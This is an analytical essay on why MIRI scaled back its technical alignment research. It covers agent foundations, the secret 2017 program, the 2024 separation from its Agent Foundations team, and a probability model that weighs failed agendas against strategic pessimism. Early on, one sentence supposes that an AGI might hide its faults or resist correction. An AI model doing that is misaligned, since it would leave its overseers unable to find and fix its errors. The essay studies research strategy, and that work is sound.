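# Why MIRI Stopped Technical Alignment Research: Failed Agendas or Strategic Pessimism

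## What did MIRI work on, and what exactly did it stop doing?

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a small nonprofit in Berkeley, California, and one of the oldest organizations concerned with the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence. From 2013 to 2020 it mainly researched, often using mathematics, how people could build machines more capable than themselves without losing control of them. Today MIRI mostly tries to persuade governments and the public that nobody should build such machines for now.

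MIRI's researchers worked on alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue what its makers or humanity intend, even when it is more capable than they are. That last condition makes the problem hard. When a chatbot gives a harmful answer, its developer can see the answer and retrain the system. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match humans across most intellectual tasks, might try to hide its faults or resist correction, and superintelligence, which would far exceed human ability, might succeed. MIRI's leaders expect that a superintelligence built with anything like present knowledge would cause human extinction.

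Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught researcher and writer, founded MIRI in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. According to a strategy update by its chief executive, Malo Bourgon (MIRI, 2024), the founders originally wanted smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, because they assumed that greater intelligence brings greater morality. Yudkowsky came to think this assumption was completely wrong, and around 2003 the institute turned to alignment. For some years it mainly built communities of people interested in clear reasoning and in risks to human survival. In 2013 it took its present name and made research its priority.

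### Agent foundations and the 2017 program

In 2013 MIRI took up agent foundations, mathematical and philosophical work on what it is to reason, decide and hold goals, intended as groundwork for alignment. It is a theory program, aimed more at theorems, definitions or formal models than at experiments on current AI systems. The rationale is that people can't check that a powerful machine has the right goal and will keep it unless they can say precisely what it means for a machine to have a goal or to choose well in light of one.

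One puzzle illustrates the work. Textbook decision theory puts the agent outside the world, like a person playing a video game, and has it pick the action with the best outcome. A real AI runs on a computer inside the world, and a good enough model of the world will include that computer. Suppose such an AI must choose between a five-dollar bill and a ten-dollar bill. It knows its own program, and it decides by searching for proofs of statements like "if I take the ten, I get so many dollars". In ordinary logic, an "if" statement is true whenever its first half is false. So if the AI takes the five, the statement "if I take the ten, I get nothing" is true simply because the AI doesn't take the ten. If it finds a proof of that statement early in its search, it takes the five, which makes the statement true. Every step is logically valid, and Löb's theorem shows that some simple agents of this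 design can find such proofs. The question "what would happen if I did otherwise?" has no clear meaning for an agent that can work out what it will do.

MIRI researchers Scott Garrabrant and Abram Demski grouped this puzzle with several related ones under the name "embedded agency". Another is how an agent can reason well about a world too large to fit in its own memory. MIRI wanted to understand the parts of agency before anyone assembled them, and did not want to build the kind of unrestrained agent these puzzles describe.

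In 2017 MIRI added a second line of work and soon made it the main one. Almost all modern AI comes from gradient descent, a procedure that adjusts a very large set of numbers, a little at a time, until the system's outputs score well. Nobody designs the resulting machinery, and people can understand very little of it. In the new program, MIRI looked for a different basis for AI, one that would let people see from the start how a system thinks. Work on agent foundations, the study of what an agent is, can be done at a whiteboard, but the new program aimed to find out how to build an alignable agent, which required code. In its *2017 Updates and Strategy* (2017), MIRI said it was hiring software engineers to prototype and test ideas, and it planned to spend $2.1 million to $2.5 million that year, compared with $1.65 million in 2015. Two years later MIRI (2019) told donors that it had doubled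 its alignment research team, with eight more research staff and a ninth about to start.

MIRI kept its 2017 program largely secret because it feared that the findings might help others build AGI sooner and so leave less time for alignment. Outsiders can read and judge the papers on agent foundations, but they mostly have to rely on MIRI's own account of the 2017 program. MIRI was also worried about time from the beginning of the program. In the 2017 document, it reported that its senior staff had come to expect AGI somewhat sooner than before. They still thought there was a medium-to-high probability that AGI would not exist in 2035, but they were already choosing research partly by whether it could produce useful results before AGI arrived.

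MIRI did not drop agent foundations when the new program began. From 2017 on, the main focus of the organization and the state of its agent foundations work have separate histories:

| Period | MIRI's main focus | Agent foundations at MIRI |
|---|---|---|
| 2000 to about 2003 | Reaching smarter-than-human AI quickly | None |
| About 2003 to 2012 | Alignment; from about 2006, building communities | Early work, led by Yudkowsky |
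| 2013 to 2016 | Agent foundations, and helping the wider alignment field get started | The main focus |
| 2017 to December 2020 | The 2017 program | Continued alongside |
| 2021 to 2022 | Regrouping and looking for a new plan | Continued, with no effort to expand the team |
| 2023 to June 2024 | Policy and communications (MIRI announced the change in January 2024) | Continued until the team left |
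| Since July 2024 | Policy and communications | No team |

### Four events, three and a half years

MIRI retreated from technical research through at least four separate decisions, which did not all affect the same people or research.

In December 2020 MIRI dropped the 2017 program as its main effort. Nate Soares, then its executive director, wrote that the push had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep their main efforts there. The main reason was slow progress. Some of the work continued, and one branch of the program still had three full-time staff at a later date. The announcement did not judge agent foundations, though readers have often thought it did. A MIRI employee told one outsider who made that mistake that the organization was scaling back the directions it had begun in 2017, not the older research.

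The leaders' withdrawal from their own research is harder to date because MIRI never announced it. According to Duncan Sabien, who worked in operations at MIRI, both Yudkowsky and Soares would have said in 2020 that they regularly spent working hours each day on a direct technical agenda, and in 2023 that they did not. The change therefore happened during or around the regrouping of 2021 and 2022, when MIRI searched for better plans, debated other alignment researchers and wrote up the views behind its pessimism. It also helped set up a shared workspace for other groups, including Redwood Research, which runs experiments on current AI systems. No team closed at this point, but the withdrawal mattered beyond the lost research hours because Yudkowsky and Soares also set MIRI's strategy.

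MIRI changed its top priority in 2023. That October it announced that Bourgon would replace Soares as its top executive. Soares wrote that morale had been low in recent years and that he had not seen many hopeful paths, but that growing public awareness of AI had begun to open political ones. In its January 2024 strategy update, MIRI said it would work for a pause, meaning an internationally enforced halt to progress toward smarter-than-human AI, and explain to a broad audience why it wanted one. Research came third, and MIRI thought it would probably matter less than the other two from then on.

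In the same January 2024 document, MIRI nevertheless promised to continue alignment research and expand the research team. Lisa Thiergart, whom MIRI had just hired to manage its research, disagreed in a footnote with the decision to demote technical research. She thought that research was MIRI's greater comparative advantage over the medium to long term, and she wanted more of it to be empirical and useful to regulators.

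Five months later, MIRI parted with its Agent Foundations team, the group around Garrabrant, Demski and Sam Eisenstat. MIRI (2024) announced the separation on June 14 in its *June 2024 Newsletter*, and it took effect at the end of the month. MIRI explained that its leaders had grown pessimistic that such work would yield significant results in time. They had considered giving the team a new focus, or making it an independent group with its own restricted funds and MIRI as only its legal and financial host, but they chose a full separation. MIRI called this "parting ways", while Abram Demski (2024), in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding*, wrote that MIRI had "eliminated" the team and that the process leading to the decision had taken up much of his research time in the first half of the year. This is the only one of the four events in which MIRI ended its support for an agent foundations team.

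Some technical work continued even then. A MIRI employee wrote in the discussion under the newsletter that MIRI still sponsored some alignment research and would probably sponsor more. In 2026 a former manager of MIRI's communications team, who had left to study alignment, said that MIRI had never stopped doing technical research and had only reduced its share of the work. The former manager declined to say how many people still did it. MIRI's public output is not technical research, however. In the autumn of 2026 it was publishing policy memos, including a collection of Chinese statements on AI governance, and a news and analysis channel called AI StopWatch.

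### Did MIRI "give up"?

MIRI's staff have objected for years to the claim that their organization gave up. The dispute intensified in April 2022, when Yudkowsky published an essay in whose title he called "death with dignity" MIRI's new strategy. He meant that people should keep working to improve humanity's chances of survival, even if those chances were very poor, but many readers thought he was surrendering.

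In a comment that Yudkowsky and Soares endorsed, a MIRI employee replied that the title was an April Fool's joke but the gloom was real. Much of MIRI's research leadership, the employee wrote, thought humanity's odds were very low and would make decisions accordingly. The employee also said that MIRI had not given up on reducing the risk and that not all of its researchers were equally gloomy. In a survey a year earlier, five of them had put the chance of a bad outcome at 66, 70, 70, 96 and 98 percent. Five replies are too few to represent the research staff, but they show that some researchers were less pessimistic than others.

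In 2023 Raemon, a regular writer on the forum LessWrong, revived the argument in a narrower form, suggesting that MIRI had at least temporarily given up on carrying out technical research agendas itself. Sabien replied that agent foundations research had "stuttered a bit" as the team went remote and its membership changed, but had never stopped, and that at least one other team had worked continuously since 2017. A second MIRI staff member called Raemon's version false and said instead that Yudkowsky and Soares did not currently see a technical agenda promising enough to work on themselves or to make the organization's overriding priority. This person argued that not knowing what to do is different from knowing and refusing to do it, but granted that one could fairly describe MIRI as adrift.

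Secrecy caused part of the confusion. MIRI published a good deal between 2013 and 2016 and much less afterwards, and some readers assumed it had become inactive. Staff replied that MIRI had written up more of its research in the earlier years, but had not necessarily done more. Given the secrecy around the 2017 program, the number of publications is a poor measure of how much work MIRI did during it.

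Rob Bensinger, of MIRI's communications staff, best explained why MIRI's leaders kept funding research despite their pessimism. He said that MIRI had no plan to solve alignment, but that an idea with "a tiny scrap of hope" was worth funding, at MIRI or elsewhere, if it lacked money. MIRI would put everything it had into an idea with significant hope, as it once did with the 2017 program. At the time, several ideas met the lower standard, but none met the higher one.

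The staff were right that MIRI was still paying researchers to work in those years. But this doesn't show that MIRI's leaders expected the research to succeed, because Bensinger's lower bar allows MIRI to fund work that they expect to fail. The staff's best example was the unbroken work on agent foundations, and MIRI ended its support for that team in June 2024. "Gave up" is still a poor description of MIRI as an organization, since it moved its effort to another way of reducing the same risk, but it is fairly close to describing how little its two most influential researchers expected from any technical program they knew of.

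There are two competing explanations for why MIRI left technical work. The failed-agenda explanation is that its own research progressed too slowly or in the wrong direction. The strategic pessimism explanation is that short timelines and a hard problem made any slow research unlikely to pay off before the deadline, the date after which alignment research comes too late to matter.

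## How do the two explanations differ, and what evidence could separate them?

People may stop doing research because they think it has failed or because they think it is sound but can't be finished in time, so the fact that MIRI stopped is poor evidence for either explanation. The explanations differ on what MIRI's leaders would have done in other circumstances, for example if they had expected to have another fifty years.

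### A research program with a deadline

Suppose a theory program succeeds only if its researchers finish the theory before the deadline and AI developers can then use it. Let T be the number of years to the deadline, M the mean number of years the research needs, and s the chance that the finished theory is usable. If the researchers have the same small chance of finishing in every year, the program succeeds with probability

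P = s × (1 − e^(−T/M))

where e is about 2.718. The expression in brackets is the chance of finishing in time. With M at 50, the researchers have roughly a 2 percent chance of finishing in any given year, and a 55 percent chance of still being at work after 30 years.

Economists use the same formula for problem solving under time pressure. *On Risk and Time Pressure* (Carnehl and Schneider, 2021) studies someone who must solve a problem by a fixed date and starts with an idea that may be fundamentally flawed. If the idea is sound, working on it produces a solution at a constant rate, and if it is flawed, the solution never comes. The person can also search for an alternative, which would take further time to turn into a solution. Someone who is optimistic about the idea and has plenty of time should start with it, switch to searching if no solution comes, and stop searching if that also takes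 too long. They leave the idea because the lack of results suggests a flaw, but they stop searching because too little time remains to use anything they might find. An observer who saw only that they had stopped could not tell which of these reasons applied.

In these terms, strategic pessimism lowers T. A failed agenda either raises M, because the research is too slow, or lowers s, because it is heading in the wrong direction. The puzzle about the five-dollar and ten-dollar bills illustrates both failures. Agent foundations would be too slow if a good account of "what would happen if I did otherwise" exists but would take two centuries to find. It would be heading in the wrong direction if someone found that account next year and it didn't help engineers who train their systems by gradient descent.

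Early theory is especially likely to go in the wrong direction. In a 2014 essay, the Global Priorities Project, a research group that studied how to choose among problems, called this "nearsightedness", because the further off a danger is, the harder it is to see what work would help against it. The group thought it quite plausible that specific research done now is worth less than a tenth of the same research done later. But it also argued for starting some research early, because when each step depends on the one before, hiring more people near the end can't make up for lost years. A theory program can start before anyone knows what it should aim at and still start too late to finish.

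The decision to quit is weak evidence of the reason for it, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the deadline is 30 years away, the research needs 50 years on average, and the theory is certain to be usable. The program then succeeds with probability 0.45, which is very good for a problem on which human survival might depend. Changing any one of these assumptions can lower that probability sharply. It drops to 0.16 if the deadline is nine years away, which was also the median forecast for AGI in a 2023 poll of most MIRI researchers. It drops to 0.14 if the research needs 200 years on average, and to 0.15 if the theory has only a 0.33 chance of being usable. A leader who gives up on anything below 0.2 would quit in all three cases.

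The formula also shows why some of MIRI's own statements don't settle which explanation is right. T and M appear in it only as a ratio, so research can be too slow only relative to a deadline. At the end of 2024, MIRI (2024) explained its change of focus by saying that progress had gone "far too slowly to prevent disaster". That means T is small compared with M, but readers can't tell from it whether MIRI had come to expect disaster sooner or progress later.

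### More time and faster research

The three cases would have different outcomes if other conditions changed. For example, governments could impose a 50-year pause, which would add 50 to T, or research could become ten times faster without a pause, which would divide M by ten.

| Case | As things stand | With a 50-year pause | With research ten times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline (T = 30, M = 50, s = 1) | 0.45 | 0.80 | above 0.99 |
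| Short time (T = 9) | 0.16 | 0.69 | 0.83 |
| Slow research (M = 200) | 0.14 | 0.33 | 0.78 |
| Wrong direction (s = 0.33) | 0.15 | 0.26 | 0.33 |

A 50-year pause more than quadruples the chances of the program that lacked only time. The slow program gains much less, because 50 years is only a quarter of what it needs. The misdirected program gains least, because its researchers already had a fair chance of finishing and no amount of time can raise its chances above 0.33. If they got 50 more years, leaders who quit for lack of time should therefore be much more eager to resume their research than leaders who quit because the research had failed.

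A pause of this length hardly distinguishes slow research (0.33) from misdirected research (0.26), but a tenfold increase in speed does. The slow program rises to 0.78, while the misdirected one reaches only its ceiling of 0.33, because its researchers arrive sooner at a theory that probably won't help. Faster research can't distinguish slow research from short time, however, because dividing M by ten changes the ratio as much as multiplying T by ten, so both comparisons are needed to tell all three cases apart.

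A tenfold speedup is now plausible for some parts of mathematics. Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 478* that the AI safety startup Resolution used AI agents to turn a large body of known mathematics into computer-checked form in about a week.

If the pause added 500 years instead of 50, the slow program would reach 0.93, while the misdirected one would stay at 0.33. MIRI wants a halt with no fixed end. Under such a halt, slowness would no longer be much of a reason to avoid a line of research, but a wrong direction still would be.

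This is harder to apply to Soares and Yudkowsky, MIRI's two most influential researchers. According to a footnote in MIRI's January 2024 strategy update, both believe that humanity shouldn't attempt alignment at its current level of cognitive ability. They would rather people enhance human intelligence first and leave alignment to the smarter people who result. In terms of the model, they think M is far too large for present-day researchers and extra time is best spent reducing it. Someone with this view might not return to the old research during a pause even if its direction had been right.

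### How far the result depends on the formula

A constant yearly chance of success is a crude model of mathematics, where results build on one another. The Global Priorities Project's *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty* suggests that when people can't guess even the order of magnitude of the effort required, each doubling of effort should add about the same chance of success. Suppose the theory needs between 3 and 500 years, with each doubling within that range equally likely to bring success. The baseline is again 0.45. A 50-year pause lifts the short-time case from 0.21 to 0.58, the slow case (with the range stretched fourfold) from 0.18 to 0.37, and the misdirected case from 0.15 to 0.21. With research ten times faster, the three cases reach 0.66, 0.63 and 0.30. The order is the same as before and most of the gaps are smaller, but a pause separates slow research from misdirected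 research somewhat better than it did with a constant yearly chance.

The formula's assumption that M is known is more fragile. *Beware point estimates of problem difficulty*, an essay on how to compare causes, warns that an average can mislead when a problem is all-or-nothing. Suppose the research needs an average of either 10 years or 90, with equal odds. The mean is still 50, but with nine years left the program's probability of success is 0.34, about double the 0.16 in the table, because it has a good chance of finishing in time if the problem is easy. Strategic pessimism therefore requires both a short deadline and some confidence that the problem isn't easy, and critics have attacked MIRI on this second point. In the discussion under the 2024 strategy update, one longtime critic argued that MIRI had once been overconfident that it could solve alignment quickly and was now probably overconfident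 that alignment was hard.

### How failure can cause pessimism

The example changed one number at a time, but a research group learns how hard a problem is largely by trying to solve it. A failed attempt could mean that the approach was bad or that the problem is hard. *Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty* (Wu, 2026) presents an economic model of this ambiguity. A solver divides limited effort among approaches, each of which may be valid or flawed, and can think up new ones. Even a valid approach works more slowly if the problem is hard, so failure on one approach changes what the solver should believe about all the others.

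This example uses values from one of Wu's illustrations. The solver starts with a 0.50 probability that the problem is hard and a 0.50 probability that any given approach is valid. A valid approach succeeds at twice the rate on an easy problem as on a hard one. After one unit of unsuccessful effort on a first approach, the probability that the problem is hard rises to 0.55, and the probability that the approach is valid falls to 0.20. After the same amount of unsuccessful effort on a second approach, the probability that the problem is hard rises to 0.59. The probability that the first approach is valid also rises slightly, to 0.21, even without further work on it, because the problem's difficulty now explains more of that approach's failure.

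Something similar could have happened at MIRI when it gave up the 2017 program in December 2020. That failure was a reason to think alignment was harder, and so to be less hopeful about agent foundations too, even if nothing had gone wrong there. It was also a weak reason to think agent foundations was less misguided than it had seemed. Wu shows that the first effect is always stronger, so the expected rate of success on an old approach falls whenever a new one fails.

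This feedback makes the two explanations harder to separate. Strategic pessimism combines a belief that timelines are short with a belief that the problem is hard. A stalled research program is no evidence that AGI is near, but MIRI may have concluded partly from its own failures that the problem is hard. If so, a failed agenda was the original cause, even if the leaders sincerely give pessimism as their reason. Difficulty also makes M harder to interpret, because slow progress in a single program looks the same whether the problem is hard, which raises M for every program, or the agenda is bad, which raises M only for that program.

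Repeated failure is weaker evidence that a problem is hard when the attempts share an assumption. In Wu's basic model, each approach is valid or flawed independently of the others, so a run of failures points toward a hard problem. One commenter on MIRI's 2024 update argued that approaches to alignment weren't independent, because perhaps ten to twenty people had ever formed original lines of attack on it and many of them thought in similar terms. The commenter compared them to late nineteenth-century physicists, who spent decades looking for the ether because they took absolute rest for granted. When everyone starts from the same mistake, progress can look impossible until someone drops it. If that happened in alignment, MIRI's failures showed less about the problem's difficulty than its leaders concluded.

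Wu also finds that the best strategy occasionally returns to abandoned approaches, and that the solver keeps thinking up new ones as long as a hard problem can still be solved. Repeated failure alone therefore doesn't make this solver quit. But Wu's solver has no fixed deadline and no better use for its time, whereas MIRI's leaders thought they had a deadline and, from 2023, more worthwhile work to do.

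### When an alternative improves

An organization can drop a research program because a better option comes up, even if T, M and s have not changed. In the same way, a person can leave a job that is going as well as ever to take a better one. Economists call what one gives up by staying the opportunity cost.

MIRI has said that something like this was part of why it changed priorities in 2023. *MIRI's April 2024 Newsletter (2024)* reports that the organization had become more pessimistic that humanity would solve alignment in time, and relatively more hopeful about agreements between governments to halt frontier AI development. In its January 2024 update, MIRI called its policy efforts "very unlikely to save us" and every other plan it knew of less likely still. When all the options are this poor, a small improvement in one can reverse their ranking. If research has a 2 percent chance of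 preventing catastrophe and political work goes from a 1 percent chance to 3 percent (again, invented figures), a rational organization would move to politics even if it had learned nothing new about its research.

Opportunity cost explains some of MIRI's retreats better than others. It can't explain the end of the 2017 program in December 2020, because by MIRI's account the political opening came more than two years later. It fits Yudkowsky and Soares, who could write and speak for a wide audience once one existed, but it fits the separation from the Agent Foundations team less well. A mathematician who works on the theory of agents wouldn't otherwise have a promising career in political persuasion, so the team mainly took money for salaries and some of the managers' attention away from MIRI's new mission.

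### Six tests

The following tests have to be applied separately to each of MIRI's four retreats, because the explanation that fits December 2020 may not fit June 2024.

1. Which came first, disappointment with the research or shorter timelines? If the leaders shortened their timelines while the research was going well, strategic pessimism is the better explanation. If the research had already stalled by the standards of their old timelines, the failed agenda is. A growing belief that alignment is hard counts for less in either direction, because earlier failures may have produced it.

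2. Did the leaders drop one program or all slow research? A near deadline is a reason to drop anything that needs decades, whatever its subject. Leaders who drop one slow program and start another have probably found fault with the program.

3. Would they resume the research if they had more time? Anyone can say so afterwards, so conditions that they attached to their pessimism at the time are better evidence. In January 2024 MIRI attached one: it had grown more doubtful that technical alignment work would pay off soon enough unless political measures won researchers extra years. That condition makes sense if time was the obstacle, and much less if the research was heading in the wrong direction.

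4. Did they fund other people's theory? Grants take money but few of the leaders' own working hours. Leaders who had lost faith only in their own agenda should want to back theorists who start from different ideas, and leaders who think that no slow theory can finish in time should see little point in it. Because MIRI was willing to fund ideas in which it saw only a little hope, a small grant is weak evidence of confidence. A refusal is more telling.

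5. What did the departing researchers believe? They knew the state of their own work better than the leaders did, and had access to much the same public evidence about the deadline. If they carried on with the same problems elsewhere, they didn't think the research had failed. Since they had put years into it, though, one researcher's change of mind would be stronger evidence than another's persistence.

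6. Was money short? If MIRI couldn't afford its researchers, it may have let them go without any change of view about theory or timelines. For the 2024 separation this looks unlikely. MIRI (2024) reported at the end of that year that it had reserves for about two years, and MIRI (2025) described its December 2025 fundraiser as its first in six years. During that fundraiser a MIRI employee wrote that the organization usually decides whether a project is worth doing and then looks for the money. Funds did become a concern later: according to MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026), the appeal brought in $3.4 million against a goal of $6 million, before two large gifts arrived, one of them $10 million. But that was a year and a half after the team had left, and in 2024 MIRI had turned down the option of hosting the team on separately raised funds, which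 would have spared its own reserves.

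## Why did MIRI give up its 2017 research program?

MIRI dropped its 2017 program in December 2020, a year after telling donors that progress was steady. The technical results are still secret, so the best evidence of its reasons is what MIRI hoped for at the start, what it reported each year and what it could afford.

### What MIRI was trying to find

*2018 Update* (Soares, 2018) gave the fullest public description of the program. MIRI wanted new low-level foundations for optimization, the search through a huge number of possibilities for ones that score well. Gradient descent is one such method, and MIRI wanted an alternative that was as broadly applicable, even if it was slower and less convenient. It also hoped to identify parts of thinking that could be made transparent, so that a person looking inside the machine would see reasoning and not just numbers. The hand-written rules of early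 AI were readable in this way, but MIRI did not want to go back to them. Finally, it planned to run software experiments on deeper alignment problems than anyone had yet put into code.

Soares, Yudkowsky and their colleague Benya Fallenstein supplied the ideas, and Fallenstein had begun a precursor to the work around 2015. MIRI's programmers wrote much of the code in Haskell, a language whose compiler checks that the parts of a program fit together before it runs.

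Soares judged the new work, as he had agent foundations, by how much "deconfusion" it brought, meaning how far it let people think about a subject without constantly talking nonsense. He wrote that at ten he was confused about infinity, as the best mathematicians of 1700 had been, but that by twenty he had learned the better concepts later mathematicians worked out and was no longer confused. He thought alignment still lacked such concepts. But clearer thinking is hard to show, and Soares conceded that for the time being people would have to recognize progress mostly through abstract arguments, with only weak support from demonstrations.

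Speed was a large part of the program's appeal. MIRI had previously known how to speed up its research only by hiring an unusual kind of mathematician, but it now believed that any excellent engineer could help it make progress faster. Soares wrote that "haste is essential", since developers might reach AGI by brute-force methods that nobody understood. But in the same document he said that naming the alignment problem precisely would probably be serial work, in which some confusions clear up only after others have. This is hard to reconcile with the hope of going faster by hiring.

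Some outsiders doubted the direction itself. In an online discussion of the update, *On MIRI's new research directions*, one commenter argued that any system able to recognize cats in pictures must be very complicated, whatever its basic parts. Even if a designer divided the complexity into units small enough for a person to grasp, the trained system would probably still be incomprehensible. Another commenter thought MIRI was using "optimization" for two different things: finding the highest value of a mathematical function and changing the world to suit an agent's preferences. If these have as little in common as the commenter believed, a more transparent method for the first might do little to make the second safe. MIRI may have had good answers to both objections, but they would have depended on work it had chosen not to publish.

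### From "a great year" to "largely failed"

MIRI started the program cautiously. In *MIRI 2017 Fundraiser and Strategy Update* (2017), it reminded donors that when experimenting, "most things tried don't work" and asked them not to expect immediate success. It aimed to hire about ten research staff over two years, mostly software engineers, and forecast a 2019 budget of $3.5 million.

A year later the mood was much better. Soares reported that none of the people involved expected the research to die soon, and that some hoped it might eventually offer a way to approach every basic alignment problem on their list. While working mainly on the new directions, he said, he had also stumbled on a solution to the original version of the "tiling agents" problem from agent foundations. That problem is roughly how an agent can justify trusting a successor as intelligent as itself. In its review of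 the year, MIRI called 2018 "a great year" and said that research had "continued apace".

By December 2019 Soares was disappointed. In a fundraising post by MIRI (2019), he said that progress had been steady but slower than expected, and that he had expected more exciting results by then. He had spent the time clearing up his own confusions and strengthening his frameworks. He considered the progress steady because he felt less confused each week. He and his colleagues would notice, for instance, that order theory, the mathematics of how things can rank above or below one another, was the right tool for three problems that had looked unrelated. He still expected exciting results "reasonably soon" and said that sizable results in this kind of research are often years apart. MIRI planned to add about ten more research staff by the end of 2021. It was already spending around $6 million a year,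 compared with the $3.5 million it had forecast.

Researchers could feel less confused every week because the program was about to succeed, or because they were getting steadily better at using a framework that leads nowhere. Only the results Soares was waiting for could have shown which was happening, and they did not come in 2020. In its summary of the year, MIRI said it had made less concrete progress than expected, so it was scaling back the work and looking for approaches more likely to succeed.

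Three or four years is a short trial for such an ambitious theory. Suppose, with invented numbers, that MIRI had started out thinking the research would take an average of either 10 years or 90, with equal odds, and that the deadline was 18 years away. The chance of finishing in time would have been 51%. After three years without a finished theory, it would still have been 42%, having fallen partly because the problem now looked harder and partly because only 15 years remained. A drop that small is hardly a reason to stop, so Soares and Yudkowsky were probably reacting to something more specific than the lack of a finished theory. They may, for example, have expected intermediate results by then that hadn't come, though outsiders don't know what those were.

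### What Soares did and did not concede

In MIRI's year-end update (2020), Soares called the program a failure because he and Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in it, not because anyone had refuted it. He named MIRI's poor implementation, the inherent difficulty of the domain and flaws in the underlying theory as possible causes, but said he was uncertain which was to blame.

What others can learn from the failure depends on its cause. If MIRI carried out a good idea badly, another team could do better with it. More time would help if the domain was hard, but not much if the theory was flawed.

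Soares wrote that the loss of hope was partly because the work was moving too slowly, given how far off he and his colleagues thought AGI might be and how difficult they thought alignment was. Because the field works under a deadline, he argued, researchers whose progress is slow enough are "better off giving up and pivoting to new projects" with a real chance of putting the first AGI systems on alignable foundations. The new projects he had in mind were still technical. In December 2020 MIRI was looking for better alignment research, and the plans it listed did not include a political campaign.

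Many at MIRI, including Soares, still had some hope for the theory and thought someone might rescue the projects, for example by correcting mistakes in MIRI's approach. Some staff stayed on to try. MIRI objected mainly that a rescue would take time away from the search for more promising plans.

That remaining hope suggests Soares did not think a flawed theory was the most likely of his three causes. His opinion deserves somewhat less weight because he had supplied part of the theory. On the other hand, he had seen all of the work and had already publicly called it a failure, which people protecting a favorite idea don't usually do.

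MIRI did not blame the pandemic for its bad year. In March 2020, it moved most of its operations out of Berkeley to more rural areas, where many researchers lived and worked together in small groups. They found that coordination and research felt faster. According to MIRI, they got feedback sooner, ran more experiments that bore on the central questions, and changed course more often as a result. MIRI described its move away from the 2017 program as the biggest of these changes. If that account is right, MIRI gave up the program partly because it had begun to test it harder.

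### Could MIRI still afford the program?

MIRI had a weak fundraiser shortly before the program's last year. It sought $1 million at the end of 2019 and raised $601,120, according to MIRI's *February 2020 Newsletter* (2020). Secrecy was one reason. MIRI's *Our 2019 Fundraiser Review* (2020) explained that some donors disagreed with the policy of not publishing, and that others felt they couldn't compare MIRI with other charities without seeing more of its research. Low cryptocurrency prices and changes to US tax law also reduced donations.

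In April 2020 MIRI (2020) announced a much larger sum, a two-year grant of $7.7 million from Open Philanthropy, a large American grantmaker. It was the biggest grant MIRI had ever received. Together with the rest of an earlier award, it provided $4.38 million a year for 2020 and 2021, about 60 percent of what MIRI then expected to spend.

The size of the grant is weak evidence of the quality of the secret research, because Open Philanthropy set the amount by combining committee members' judgments and saw the basic pros and cons much as it had in earlier years. The money was for general support, so MIRI did not have to continue any particular program to keep it.

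MIRI spent slightly more than $7.4 million in 2020, above its central forecast of $6.8 million, mainly because it relocated staff and took precautions against COVID-19. Besides the Open Philanthropy money, it received $903,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which also supports work on risks to humanity's future, and about $1.1 million from other donors. Its total income was about $6.4 million, roughly $1 million less than it spent.

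MIRI could easily cover the gap. It had told donors in 2019 that a fully successful appeal would give it 15 to 18 months of cash, and the appeal fell short by only about three weeks' spending. It expected to spend $6 million to $7.5 million in 2021, so it was not planning large cuts after dropping its main program. It also decided not to hold a fundraiser that winter, which it would have had good reason to do if it had ended the program for lack of money. MIRI explained that support had already been strong and that it would make its case to donors once its plans were more solid.

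### Did secrecy slow the research?

In 2017 MIRI said that it would keep its exploratory research private at least until late that year, and that in the fall it would consider making some projects public. In November 2018 it announced a much broader policy, "nondisclosed-by-default", under which most results would stay inside MIRI unless someone explicitly decided to release them.

Soares used two comparisons to explain the danger of publishing. Interval arithmetic calculates with an upper and a lower bound instead of a single number, so the user knows how large the error can be. It makes calculations more reliable but no faster, so its discovery could not have accelerated AI. Probability theory can't identify a cat in a photograph, but researchers relied on it heavily to develop the machine learning systems that can. Soares thought MIRI should share a theory of alignment as widely as possible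 if it resembled interval arithmetic, but that sharing one that resembled probability theory might bring AGI closer. He did not think anyone could tell in advance which of the two a theory would resemble.

He added that this risk would matter less if AGI was close, because other people would have little time to build on MIRI's ideas. The worry about helping AI developers was therefore strongest if AGI was fairly distant, and MIRI's researchers disagreed about whether it was.

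Other reasons for secrecy would also have applied if the deadline had been near. Researchers who worried about the consequences of their ideas had begun to avoid having them. After MIRI organized closed retreats, they reported thinking more freely and brainstorming more widely. Writing for outsiders also took time. Soares compared MIRI's results at the time to the notebooks of the physicist Michael Faraday, which few people needed to read once James Clerk Maxwell had condensed their content into a few equations.

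Soares expected the policy to make it harder for MIRI to recruit and assess researchers, raise money, work with people elsewhere and get scientific feedback from them. He called these drawbacks substantial and thought MIRI would face most of them in full, but he still predicted "a significant net speed-up". Two years later MIRI was giving up the program, partly because it was too slow. That is hardly a success for the policy, though the prediction may still have been right, since the work might have gone even more slowly in public.

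Abram Demski came to the opposite view at MIRI. After leaving in 2024, he wrote that secretive research lacks the feedback loops of public research, and his impression was that this slows it down significantly. Highly secretive work had also left him feeling somewhat burned out. People at MIRI had always had the idea that something would happen if the researchers came up with something good enough, but what would happen was unclear, at least to him. Demski is best known for agent foundations, and he was describing secretive work at MIRI in general, not directly reporting why the 2017 program failed.

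MIRI had evidence that researchers produce ideas more freely in private, and Demski complained that ideas get less correction there. Both can be true, because the claims are partly about different stages of research. In his 2019 report, Soares describes spending his time repairing his own frameworks, which sounds more like a shortage of correction than a shortage of ideas and so favors Demski. MIRI did have some internal checks, since the Haskell compiler could reject a malformed program and researchers could check whether a proof worked. But a compiler can't detect that a researcher has chosen the wrong problem or confused two meanings of "optimization".

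Outsiders had predicted some of this. In the discussion of *On MIRI's new research directions*, one participant accepted the policy as sensible for a group that cared only about making progress. Another argued that several independent teams would be unlikely to miss the same fatal flaw. A student planning a dissertation on limiting the power of AI agents worried about duplicating insights MIRI already had but wasn't sharing. Someone else pointed out that future recruits, who prepare by reading published work, sometimes for years before they apply, would now have less to read.

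Secrecy probably slowed the program, but nobody can say by how much. If secrecy was the main problem, the program failed because of poor implementation, the first of Soares's three causes, and its failure shows little about whether the theory was sound.

### A slow program and an old deadline

Soares judged the program against a deadline that already worried MIRI when it launched the program in 2017. In explaining the December 2020 decision, he cited slow progress and did not say that AGI had come to seem nearer. The research had already fallen behind his expectations a year earlier. Time pressure helps explain why MIRI would not wait another decade for results, but not why a program that had looked fast enough in 2018 looked too slow in 2020.

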